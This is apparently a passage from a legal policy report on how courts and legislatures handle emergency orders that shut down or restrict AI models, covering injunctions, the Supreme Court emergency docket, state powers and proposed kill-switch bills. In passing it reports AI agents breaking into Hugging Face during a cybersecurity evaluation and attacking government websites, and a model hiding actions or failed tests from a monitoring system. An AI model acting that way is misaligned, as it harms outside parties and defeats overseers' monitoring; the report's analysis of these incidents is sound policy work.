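A judge can block part of an emergency order and leave the rest in force. The court could let a company restore a model only with a tested filter, or only to existing customers. These conditions may remove most of the danger and most of the company's loss. They work less well for an order that bans publishing a model's weights, since a judge cannot supervise copies that anyone can download.

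### Why Anthropic received both vacatur and an injunction

In August 2026 the government asked Lin to send the designation back to the Department of War without cancelling it. The Ninth Circuit had once left a flawed environmental approval in place because cancelling it could have caused blackouts, but Lin saw no comparable danger here. Better paperwork also could not have fixed the errors, because Hegseth had violated the substance of § 3252 and had no authority for the boycott.

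The government then argued that Anthropic could not have an injunction as well. It relied on *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), in which the Supreme Court said that an injunction is unnecessary if vacatur fully repairs the harm. Lin answered that vacatur could cancel Hegseth's actions but would not give Anthropic relief on its constitutional claims over the President's instruction. It also would not stop agencies from carrying out that instruction again or retaliating in some other way.

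The government also objected that a court cannot issue a declaration against the President. Lin replied that the President was not a party and that her relief applied to the agencies carrying out his instruction. She refused to delay the injunction for a week, because the government had obeyed the earlier injunction for months without showing any harm from it.

*CASA* did not bar the injunction, because it protected the company that had sued. A company facing a one-off safety order may have a harder time getting both vacatur and an injunction, since vacatur may be enough if the agency has made one mistake and shows no hostility. For an injunction, the company needs evidence that officials are likely to repeat the conduct, such as a public threat or a letter reserving the power to reimpose the order.

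### Bonds

Federal rules require a plaintiff who wins a TRO or preliminary injunction to post security, in an amount the judge sets, to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to have been wrongly granted. In March 2025 President Trump told agencies to demand this security when plaintiffs seek injunctions against the government. A year later, Judge Lin required only $100 from Anthropic.

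A larger bond would rarely stop a leading AI developer, but it could stop a customer the size of Legion. Judges often set a token amount when a plaintiff is asserting constitutional rights, since otherwise only rich plaintiffs could get protection. The government would also have trouble proposing a sensible figure for an AI order, because its expected financial loss may be close to zero, while no bond could pay for a catastrophe. A plaintiff who wins a permanent injunction does not need to post a bond.

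### Evidence that only the judge sees

The government may say that its best evidence is classified and offer to show it to the judge alone. Congress has allowed this in challenges to terrorist designations. In *Al Haramain*, the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury could use classified evidence against an Islamic charity but should have reduced the unfairness, for example by giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material.

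Judges can also decide a case without the secret evidence. The government submitted classified material to the Supreme Court in the TikTok case, and the justices upheld the law without considering the material. Justice Gorsuch welcomed that choice and wrote that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns.

AI cases make the problem worse because a judge may need the company's engineers to interpret the evidence. Suppose a classified test appears to show that a model can break into a power station's controls. The engineers might recognise that the testers had turned off a filter or had given the model a password that no real attacker would have. The judge and the company's outside lawyers would probably not notice. The government can often disclose the prompts, the model's answers and the test settings while still protecting its sources. If it refuses, a judge has good reason to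 give the result less weight, especially when the company already employs people with the necessary security clearance.

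## The Supreme Court's emergency docket and the timing of rulings

When a trial judge blocks an emergency order, or refuses to, the losing side can ask higher courts to change that ruling within days. Some of these requests reach the Supreme Court's emergency docket, where the justices decide whether to block or revive a measure before they hear the case in full. If the measure lasts only a few weeks, that decision may be the last one with any practical effect.

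### From the trial court to the justices

The losing side normally asks the trial judge for a stay first, and then a three-judge panel of the court of appeals. If both refuse, it applies to the justice responsible for that circuit. Justice Elena Kagan handles the Ninth Circuit and Chief Justice John Roberts the D.C. Circuit. That justice decides whether to refer the application to the full Court, and referrals have become more common in recent years, according to ProPublica. The full Court needs five votes to grant a stay. Judges at any level can also issue an administrative stay, which pauses the disputed order for a few days while they read the papers, without deciding who is likely to win.

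Temporary restraining orders (TROs) are harder to appeal than preliminary injunctions because they expire so soon. In February 2025 a TRO was keeping Hampton Dellinger, the head of an agency that protects whistleblowers, in office. The government acknowledged the difficulty when it asked the Supreme Court (2025) to let it remove him, and the justices left the request pending until the TRO was due to expire. But in April they suspended a TRO over teacher-training grants because it worked like a preliminary injunction. An AI company that wins a short TRO will therefore probably keep it for its full term.

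The government does not always ask for a stay. In Anthropic's California case, Judge Lin delayed the March injunction by one week. The Justice Department appealed during that week, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026), and then let the injunction take effect.

### What the Court asks before granting a stay

The standard test for a stay pending appeal comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), in which a man sought to remain in the United States while he appealed his deportation. Courts weigh much the same four factors as for a preliminary injunction. Likely success and irreparable harm matter most, and a mere possibility of either is not enough.

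Under *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2010), the Supreme Court also requires a "reasonable probability" that four justices would vote to hear the case and a "fair prospect" that a majority would reverse. The government usually meets the first requirement easily when a judge has blocked a national policy. In *Trump v. CASA*, for example, the Court said the dispute over universal injunctions "plainly warrants" its review. An order that affects only one AI company might not warrant review.

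The justices have also been receptive to the argument that the government suffers irreparable harm whenever a court blocks its policy. Roberts wrote in 2012 that a state suffers such harm when a court stops it from enforcing its own statutes. *The Regrettable Rebirth of Irreparable Harm to the Government* (Yaradi, 2026) criticises applying similar reasoning to presidential policies. If blocking a policy always counts as irreparable harm, the government never has to prove such harm. The argument is especially weak when an emergency order may exceed the statute it relies on, because Congress may never have approved the policy.

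Lower courts can emphasize different factors than the Supreme Court does. The D.C. Circuit, for example, refused Anthropic a stay based on the balance of harms alone. The government had also argued that the exclusive-review clause left the court no power to grant a stay, but the judges did not need to decide that question. If the government is right, a company covered by the clause may have to remain under an unlawful order until the final ruling.

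### How far interim orders bind lower courts

A stay decides only what happens during the lawsuit, but since 2025 the Supreme Court has expected other judges to take its interim orders into account in similar cases. That May, it let President Trump remove members of two labour agencies while they challenged their dismissals. A trial judge in Maryland then reinstated three dismissed members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. On 23 July the Court suspended that ruling in *Trump v. Boyle*, saying that its interim orders do not settle the merits but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". Vladeck, a law professor who follows the docket closely, described this as the Court's first attempt to explain why its unsigned orders have this effect, and found the explanation unpersuasive.

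Less than a month later, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended the part of a ruling that would have restored about $783 million in research grants. The Court relied on its April order about teacher-training grants, which had indicated that such claims belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote both to suspend that part of the ruling and to leave in force the part that cancelled the agency's guidance.

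In an opinion joined only by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, Justice Neil Gorsuch went further than *Boyle*. He wrote that lower court judges are "never free to defy" the Court and that the reasoning of the April order "binds lower courts", according to the news site SCOTUSblog. The trial judge, William Young, later apologised in court and said he had not realised he was expected to treat such an order as precedent.

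Under these cases, one company's defeat could affect the next company's challenge. Suppose the justices let an export order against one AI developer take effect while the developer sues. A judge hearing a second developer's challenge would probably have to give the government's claimed harm similar weight. The second developer could still argue that the evidence of danger was weaker in its case, or that officials were retaliating against it. If the justices had given no reasons, the lawyers would have to guess which differences mattered.

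The Court still sometimes gives no explanation for its emergency rulings. Vladeck (2026) noted with dismay in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025* that on 29 September 2026 it granted an unexplained stay in *D.V.D.*, a dispute over deporting people to countries other than their own.

### The government's record

The second Trump administration had filed 41 emergency applications by 28 September 2026, according to *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush* (Walker, 2026). The Biden administration filed 19 in four years, and the Bush and Obama administrations together filed eight in sixteen years.

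The government has won most of the decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* counted 21 favourable rulings out of 27 between January 2025 and January 2026, or 78 percent. That count leaves out cases in which the justices put off a decision, which usually left the government blocked. Supreme Court Report's *Emergency Applications* gives a more recent and much lower figure of 6 grants out of 12 over twelve months. The two sources may use different methods, because *Emergency Applications* also shows fewer government wins for the earlier period. It reports that the Court and individual justices granted only 20 of 292 requests from all applicants, though many of the requests were probably weak.

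These figures probably overstate the government's chances of reviving an emergency order against an AI company, because the government chooses which defeats to take to the Supreme Court. It did not take Lin's injunction there.

### Is the docket a good way to decide?

The Justice Department told Walker that without quick relief, litigation could delay any administration's priorities for years. Executive Functions' *Supreme Court Emergency Orders and Trump 2.0* describes the dilemma. Leaving an illegal policy in force for years makes people suffer needlessly, but blocking a lawful one for that long deprives an elected president of much of a term. The argument for speed is particularly strong when a trial judge has mistakenly restored access to a model that helps people attack hospitals, because an ordinary appeal might take a year.

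Critics object that the Court decides large questions with too little information and explanation. Its majority opinions and orders on these applications averaged 732 words in the 2024 term, while dissents averaged 2,731, according to SCOTUSblog's *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack* (2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson said in September 2026 that frequent use of the docket was having a "potentially corrosive effect" on the courts. Justice John Marshall Harlan had complained about haste decades earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, calling the Court's pace "almost irresponsibly feverish".

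*Nken* shows how a hurried court can rely on a doubtful fact. The Court said that deportation was not always irreparable, partly because the government had told it that people who won their appeals could come back. In 2012 the Justice Department admitted it was not confident that the process for returning them had worked as consistently as its brief implied.

An AI case could easily raise the same problem. The justices can decide fairly quickly whether "export" covers remote use of a model, because the answer depends mostly on texts that both sides can read. They are much less able to judge in two weeks whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything new, especially if the trial judge held no hearing on the evidence. The emergency docket therefore suits legal disputes over emergency orders better than factual ones.

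### How long courts have taken

The table shows days from the start of each measure. In the Pentagon Papers dispute, the measure was a court order, so the count starts when the government sued.

| Measure | Began | First ruling on whether to block it | Days | Latest main ruling | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | 8 April 1952 | 9 April: TRO refused | 1 | 2 June 1952: Supreme Court | 55 |
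| Pentagon Papers | 15 June 1971 | 15 June: publication halted | 0 | 30 June 1971: Supreme Court | 15 |
| Eviction ban | 4 September 2020 | 29 October: injunction refused | 55 | 26 August 2021: Supreme Court | 356 |
| Workplace vaccine rule | 5 November 2021 | 6 November: rule suspended | 1 | 13 January 2022: Supreme Court | 69 |
| TikTok law | 24 April 2024 | 6 December: law upheld | 226 | 17 January 2025: Supreme Court | 268 |
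| Worldwide tariffs | 2 April 2025 | 22 April: TRO refused | 20 | 20 February 2026: Supreme Court | 324 |
| Anthropic ban and § 3252 designation | 27 February 2026 | 26 March: injunction granted | 27 | 27 August 2026: trial court | 181 |
| Anthropic § 4713 designation | 3 March 2026 | 8 April: stay refused | 36 | 25 September 2026: D.C. Circuit | 206 |

The eviction and vaccine rulings were formally interim, but they ended both measures in practice. Neither Anthropic dispute had finished by late November.

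A challenger who wins early may still have to wait for relief while the government appeals. A judge blocked the steel seizure on day 21, but the court of appeals suspended the ruling the next day, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court decided the case. The trade court ruled against the tariffs on day 56, but importers kept paying during the appeals. Winning late still helped the importers because they could seek refunds, but an AI company could not seek a refund for lost sales.

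Anthropic's § 4713 case moved slowly even on an expedited schedule. The D.C. Circuit heard argument 41 days after ordering it and ruled 129 days later.

### Which measures finish before courts rule

Shutting down a model takes effect within hours, so a court is unlikely to rule before the model goes offline. A later ruling still matters if the order remains in force, because the company can switch the model back on. The June export restrictions, however, lasted only 18 days. Of the eight first rulings in the table, only three came that quickly, and only the Pentagon Papers dispute was over by then. If officials need a model offline for just two weeks while engineers build a filter, they will probably get those two weeks even if the order is unlawful.

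Who has to go to court also affects the timing. The government needed a judge's order to stop the newspapers, so it had a reason to argue its case immediately. Lutnick did not need one in June, and any delay would have favoured him.

A training pause has to last for weeks to achieve anything, which gives the courts more time to intervene. But courts released the challengers from the government's measures within 30 days in only two of the eight disputes, those over the vaccine rule and the Pentagon Papers. Judge Lin granted Anthropic's injunction on day 27 but delayed it by a week, so it took effect on day 34.

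A judge may also decide that a short measure is not worth blocking. In June 2021 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to leave the CDC's eviction ban in place. Justice Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, believed the CDC had exceeded its powers but let the ban stand because it was due to end in a few weeks. Three days after the ban expired, the CDC issued a narrower one, which the Court ended within 23 days. A president who renews a 30-day pause on AI training could therefore face a much faster ruling the second time.

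Delay can also hurt the government. If a trial judge blocks a 30-day pause on day 10, government lawyers have 20 days to seek relief from the court of appeals and then the Supreme Court. The justices took 28 days to rule on the research grants application alone. Before the pause could resume, the developers would probably finish their training runs, or at least get well past the point the government feared.

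An order to delete a model is different because only a ruling before the deadline can save the model. In 1952 the steel companies' lawyers went to a judge's home on the night of the seizure and got a hearing for the next morning. Even that would be too slow to stop an order to erase every copy of a model's weights within two hours. Once the company complied, it could sue only for compensation or to prevent another such order.

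In *D.V.D.*, the government took a step that cannot easily be reversed before the Supreme Court had heard argument. In June 2025 the Court suspended a ruling that had protected eight men whom the government was trying to send to South Sudan, and the government then deported them. The Court is due to hear argument on 9 December 2026, more than 17 months later.

Judges should therefore be much more willing to grant an administrative stay of an order to delete model weights than of a temporary shutdown order, especially if the company disconnects the machines holding the weights in the meantime.

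## State emergency orders against out-of-state developers

A governor who wants to shut down a dangerous model can draw on the state's general "police power" to protect health and safety. A president has no such general power, because the federal government has only the powers the Constitution gives it. The governor's difficulty is geographic reach, since the developer is usually based in another state and its model serves the whole country.

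### Where a governor's power comes from

Governors get most of their emergency powers from state statutes, which let them declare an emergency and then issue orders with the force of law. California's Emergency Services Act is especially broad because it lets the governor exercise "all police power vested in the state" within the affected area. In 2021 a California appeals court confirmed that this power includes making new rules.

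Courts in some other states took a narrower view during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (2020), Wisconsin's highest court voted 4–3 to strike down a stay-at-home order three weeks after the legislature sued. It held that the state's top health official, Andrea Palm, had issued the order without following the procedure for emergency rules and had no statutory power to confine people to their homes or close businesses. The case did not concern the governor's own powers, but in 2021 the same court held that he could not keep declaring new emergencies over the same pandemic without the legislature's approval.

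The Michigan case began when medical providers challenged Governor Gretchen Whitmer's limits on non-urgent procedures. A federal judge asked the Michigan Supreme Court whether state law gave her the power to impose them. A 1976 statute let an emergency last longer than 28 days only if the legislature agreed. The legislature extended Whitmer's emergency once, through 30 April 2020, and then refused to extend it again. In October the justices held unanimously that her authority under that statute had ended after 30 April. They also struck down, by 4–3, a 1945 statute that let a governor issue whatever "reasonable" orders she thought necessary, with no time limit. The majority held that this gave the governor the legislature's power.

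Voters and legislators also limited governors' emergency powers. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that emergency declarations expire after 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Frazier's *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) describes a wider shift of emergency authority from governors to legislatures, and argues that legislatures should prepare to use it. He notes that 35 state constitutions contain Cold War provisions for keeping government running after a disaster, and that courts have hardly ever interpreted them.

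These limits matter less for a two-week shutdown of a model than for a long restriction on training, because even a strict time limit usually leaves a governor several weeks to act alone.

### Does an AI incident count as an emergency?

States define emergencies differently. California's definition covers conditions of "extreme peril to the safety of persons and property", and its examples include epidemics, energy shortages and cyberterrorism. The danger must also be likely to overwhelm a single city or county. Florida's definition covers any "natural, technological, or manmade" event that causes or may cause substantial harm.

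An attack by AI agents that disabled several hospitals would probably meet either definition. A laboratory test showing that a model *could* disable hospitals is a harder case. Florida's wording covers threats, but a judge might ask whether the harm was likely to happen in Florida, and how soon.

Governors have declared emergencies over cyberattacks. Louisiana's governor did so in 2019 after ransomware hit several school systems, which let the state send experts to help. Sending help to schools is very different from ordering an out-of-state company to withdraw a product. A developer would therefore do better to accept that an emergency exists and argue that the state's emergency statute does not authorise the order.

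### What Newsom ordered and what he proposed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has not tried to use his existing emergency powers against an AI company. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, gives instructions to state agencies, including 2027 deadlines for carrying out two new laws on independent AI auditors. It does not declare an emergency or require any developer to do anything.

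Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November on changing state law, covering a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, auditors working inside AI laboratories, independent checks on companies' safety documents, and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. He had vetoed a bill containing some of these ideas two years earlier, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order did not itself require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

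*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes proposed powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. A company could therefore avoid the order by cooperating.

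Both powers need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If a serious incident happened before a law passed, the governor could still try to use the Emergency Services Act. A company challenging the order would argue that California would not be seeking a shutdown power if its governor already had one, though legislators may only want a bill to remove doubt.

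### Jurisdiction over a company in another state

If an out-of-state company ignores a governor's order, the state will need a court to enforce it. That court must have personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the particular defendant. A company can be sued over almost anything in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. A court in another state has jurisdiction only if the company deliberately directed its activities at that state and the dispute relates to those activities.

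A developer that sells subscriptions in a state will rarely succeed in arguing that the state's courts lack jurisdiction over it. In *Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District* (2021), the Supreme Court let people injured in Montana and Minnesota sue Ford there because it actively served both markets, even though it had first sold their cars in other states. A small laboratory that only posts free model weights online has a better argument. California seldom needs to rely on sales, because by Governor Newsom's count 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there.

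A developer can sue the responsible state officials in federal court before the state sues to enforce the order. *Ex parte Young* (1908) allows this when the plaintiff seeks to stop a continuing violation of federal law. But under *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1984), a federal judge cannot order state officials to obey state law, so a company with an argument like the one in *Palm* must normally take it to a state court. If the state has already sued to enforce the order, a federal judge may have to let the state court decide.

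A developer may prefer to sue in its home state. In *Defense Distributed v. Grewal* (2020), the Fifth Circuit let a Texas company sue New Jersey's attorney general in Texas over a letter demanding that it stop publishing files for 3D-printed guns. Other courts may be less willing to exercise jurisdiction over an out-of-state official, so suing in the governor's state is safer.

### The Commerce Clause after *Pork Producers*

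The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. The Supreme Court has inferred from this that states' power to regulate such commerce is limited even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine mainly restricts protectionism, so a governor who banned every model except one made by a local company would almost certainly lose in court.

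An order that treats all developers alike has been much easier to defend since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. The state consumes about 13 percent of the country's pork and produces almost none, so farmers in other states bore most of the cost. They argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected that rule because many ordinary state laws affect conduct in other states.

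The farmers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a neutral law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost 5–4, but five justices thought they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, which gives AI companies some hope. One of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, still voted against the farmers because she thought a court could not weigh money against the moral benefits of treating animals better. A judge may find it easier to compare the costs of a shutdown with a risk to hospitals, since both concern practical harm.

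*Pork Producers* also preserves the distinction between selling a product in a state and acting entirely outside it. The Court distinguished an earlier case about an Illinois law that directly regulated share sales between people with no connection to Illinois. By the same reasoning, Florida can ban a company from offering a model to Floridians more easily than it can stop engineers in San Francisco from training one. Florida could reply that a trained model might attack computers in Florida even if nobody sold it there. That is a good reason to regulate attacks, but using it to justify a ban on training would let any state halt the same training run.

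### Conflict with federal law and foreign policy

Federal law overrides state law when Congress says so, when it has left no room for state rules on a subject, or when a company cannot obey both. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order against such laws on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states and threatening some of their federal funding.

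The order cannot displace a state law by itself, because the Constitution gives priority to "the Laws of the United States" and a president's policy is not one of those laws. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), an identity theft case, the Supreme Court wrote that federal law prevails, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers". The task force therefore needs a statute or a constitutional argument to win a case.

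Trump's advisers seem to have recognised this, since the order also called for a proposal to Congress. The White House published one in March 2026, but Congress had apparently not enacted it by the autumn. Newsom complained in September of "inaction by Congress", and in November he was still asking it to adopt California's approach.

Some emergency orders might survive even if Congress passed the March proposal. The law firm MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* (2026) explains that the proposal treats AI development as inherently interstate and leaves states more freedom to regulate use. Cutting off customers in one state looks like regulating use, while capping recursive self-improvement looks like regulating development. But MBHB warns that the two are hard to separate, partly because developers train models on their customers' conversations. The firm also doubts that federal agencies could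 use old statutes to override state AI laws, because of the major questions doctrine.

A specific federal order would conflict more strongly with a state emergency order. If the president used the Defense Production Act to make a developer supply a model to the armed forces, a governor could not punish the company for obeying. A state also cannot directly regulate federal operations, so a military base could keep using the model. By contrast, the White House Accord is voluntary and binds no state.

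The company might also argue that the governor had interfered in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to block a California law requiring insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because it conflicted with agreements the president had made with Germany and other countries over unpaid claims. A similar agreement with China on AI might limit governors even if Congress had not voted on it. Without such an agreement, this objection is weak against an order protecting local hospitals. It would be stronger if a governor banned a model because of a foreign government's policies.

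### What the pandemic cases say about deference

Federal courts have long given states room to handle emergencies. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine on Henning Jacobson, who had refused a smallpox vaccination. The Court said judges should intervene if a health measure had no real connection to public health or plainly violated constitutional rights. The local health board had acted under a statute, so the case does not support emergency orders that a governor issues without statutory authority.

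In May 2020 the Supreme Court refused, 5–4, to lift California's limits on church attendance in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that officials need especially broad latitude when the science is uncertain. Six months later, after Justice Barrett replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the Court voted 5–4 to block New York's limits on religious services in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*. New York had capped some services at 10 people but set no cap for many nearby businesses.

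The change mainly affected religious claims. Gyms and restaurants that challenged their closures in federal court usually lost, because judges require little justification for economic regulations. An AI company will therefore want to show that the order restricts speech or punishes the company for its views. It can also argue, as the churches did, that it was treated unevenly. If a governor withdraws one model but leaves an equally capable competitor on sale, it is harder to believe that the model was withdrawn for being too dangerous.

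### Asking a judge first

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, instead sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The Florida Office of the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities as well as Altman. Uthmeier brought ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and asked for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

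OpenAI moved the case to federal court. Florida called OpenAI's reasons "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). By September the case was back in Highlands County.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the judge there for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. He cited OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and their attempted attacks on US government websites. He also wanted the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from making the chatbot seem human, for example by having it speak in the first person. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly supported such limits and "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

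OpenAI responded in a press statement that it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. This is a reasonable answer to the mast argument, because a company can want every developer to slow down without wanting to stop alone while its competitors continue. OpenAI had also recently paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause makes an immediate injunction look less necessary, though Florida could answer that OpenAI was free to end it at any time. No ruling on the request seems to have been reported by early December.

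The request to halt development is the weakest part of Florida's motion. Its consumer protection claims concern what OpenAI told Floridians about ChatGPT and how the product treats them. Those claims support an order to correct false advertising or protect children's data much better than an order about unreleased models. Most of the development also takes place outside Florida, and in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a carmaker to change its lawful conduct in other states. The incidents Florida cites give it a better argument on public nuisance, particularly if it can show that agents attacked computers in Florida.

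California also sued OpenAI, on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Location is less of an obstacle for California because OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

If a state goes to a judge first, the company can't complain that it had no hearing, and the state must prove its case before anyone has to comply. But a ruling may come too late to stop an attack in progress. Florida's request was apparently still undecided after two months. A state with evidence of immediate danger can reduce the delay by asking for a restraining order that lasts a few days.

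### One state's order and a nationwide shutdown

Suppose criminals use a model to disable computers at six hospitals in one state. The governor declares an emergency and orders the model's out-of-state developer to cut off all access within the state for 14 days or pay $1 million a day. The developer earns $10 million a day from the model nationwide, 4 percent of it in that state.

The developer can use billing addresses to block its direct customers in the state. But most people use the model through other companies' products, and the developer sees only those companies' servers, so it can't tell where each user is. It says the only way to be sure of complying by the deadline is to shut the model down everywhere, which would cost it $10 million a day instead of $400,000.

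If the emergency is real and an out-of-state developer does business in the state, the developer would probably lose a challenge on either point. The order's validity also depends on whether the state's statute lets a governor give orders to a private company outside the affected area. If the statute mentions only evacuations and supplies, the developer may have a winning claim in state court.

In federal court, the developer's best claim is under *Pike*. The governor would answer with *Pork Producers*, in which farmers made a similar complaint. Because meat from one pig goes to many states, they said they would have to raise far more pigs to California's standard than Californians would eat. But a pork producer could still stop selling in California and sell elsewhere, and its product would at worst become more expensive. This developer cannot leave one state without leaving all fifty, and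 hospitals in the other forty-nine may be using the model to repair their own software.

*Pike* also allows a judge to ask whether the state could protect itself with less effect on other states, and it probably could. The developer could block its direct customers in the state the same day and suspend the accounts the criminals had used. It could require the companies that resell its model to block users in the state within three days. The governor could tell state agencies to stop using the model. Some criminals would get around these measures, but they could also get around a strict statewide ban by connecting through a computer in another state.

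A judge would therefore have good reason to let the order stand for customers the developer can identify and to suspend the fines for the rest. The developer would have to prove that it cannot locate the other users. Companies have located users by state before, though imperfectly. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked access in Mississippi over a state age-verification law, and some people outside the state lost access because their phone traffic passed through servers there. xAI likewise changed Grok in Minnesota when that state banned "nudification".

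The result could change if the developer had known about the problem for a year and had chosen not to pay for location controls, because a judge would then be less willing to attribute the nationwide shutdown to the governor. It could also change if the criminals were still inside the hospitals' systems and using accounts that nobody could identify. A shutdown of a few hours might then be the only measure that worked, and it would cause much smaller losses in other states than a 14-day ban.

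## Writing an emergency AI statute that survives litigation

Officials who want to stop a dangerous model have to rely on export, procurement or disaster laws written for other purposes. A statute designed for AI emergencies could settle many of the resulting legal disputes in advance, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

### Bills before Congress

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, contains no general power to stop a model. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, or pay up to $1 million a day. The attorney general could seek an injunction, but only to enforce the bill's own requirements. Such an injunction might still take a model offline if a company released it in breach of its own framework.

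The sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*) lists no power to halt or withdraw a model either. The draft would instead have a Commerce Department official report each year on gaps in the department's legal powers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state AI laws.

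Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency power, after certain incidents, to order a company to suspend accounts, cut off users or shut a model down. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

Other proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before any advanced model is released. In September, senators were negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington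 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently.

A new Congress convenes in January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

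### Naming the power and its trigger

Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could license AI models, because the major questions doctrine requires clear authorisation. An emergency statute should therefore name each activity that officials may stop, such as selling, running or training a model. A general power to "regulate" AI would be risky, because the Supreme Court read that word narrowly in the tariff case.

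The Kill Switch Act is specific about shutting models down but does not mention stopping a training run. It also covers only companies that offer such technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it might not reach a model that a company is still testing privately.

The bill's trigger is a greater problem. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires that an incident has already occurred. A laboratory test showing that a model could disable hospitals would not be enough. Yet some of the listed incidents have no minimum level of harm. One is a model concealing an action from a monitoring system, which could include a coding agent that hides a failed test. The Secretary could therefore act on a trivial incident,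 though her response would have to be proportionate.

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so OpenAI could have claimed this exclusion. The government would have answered that the test stopped being controlled once the agents attacked another company. The bill should state whether the exclusion still applies in that situation.

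The Great American AI Act has a more useful definition of catastrophic risk, but it attaches no emergency power to that definition. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that specified causes, such as weapons assistance or an unsupervised cyberattack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has also given lawmakers a draft that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Critics objected that this would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable.

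Any numerical threshold invites that objection, but a vague trigger has its own problems. The SAFE AI Act's trigger is a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that such a phrase does not specify what evidence officials need. A reviewing judge would also have little to check.

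### Discretion and its limits

After *Loper Bright*, a drafter who wants an agency to have discretion should state expressly which terms the agency may define. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. This is sensible, because a fixed threshold for computing power would miss dangerous models that companies learn to train with less of it.

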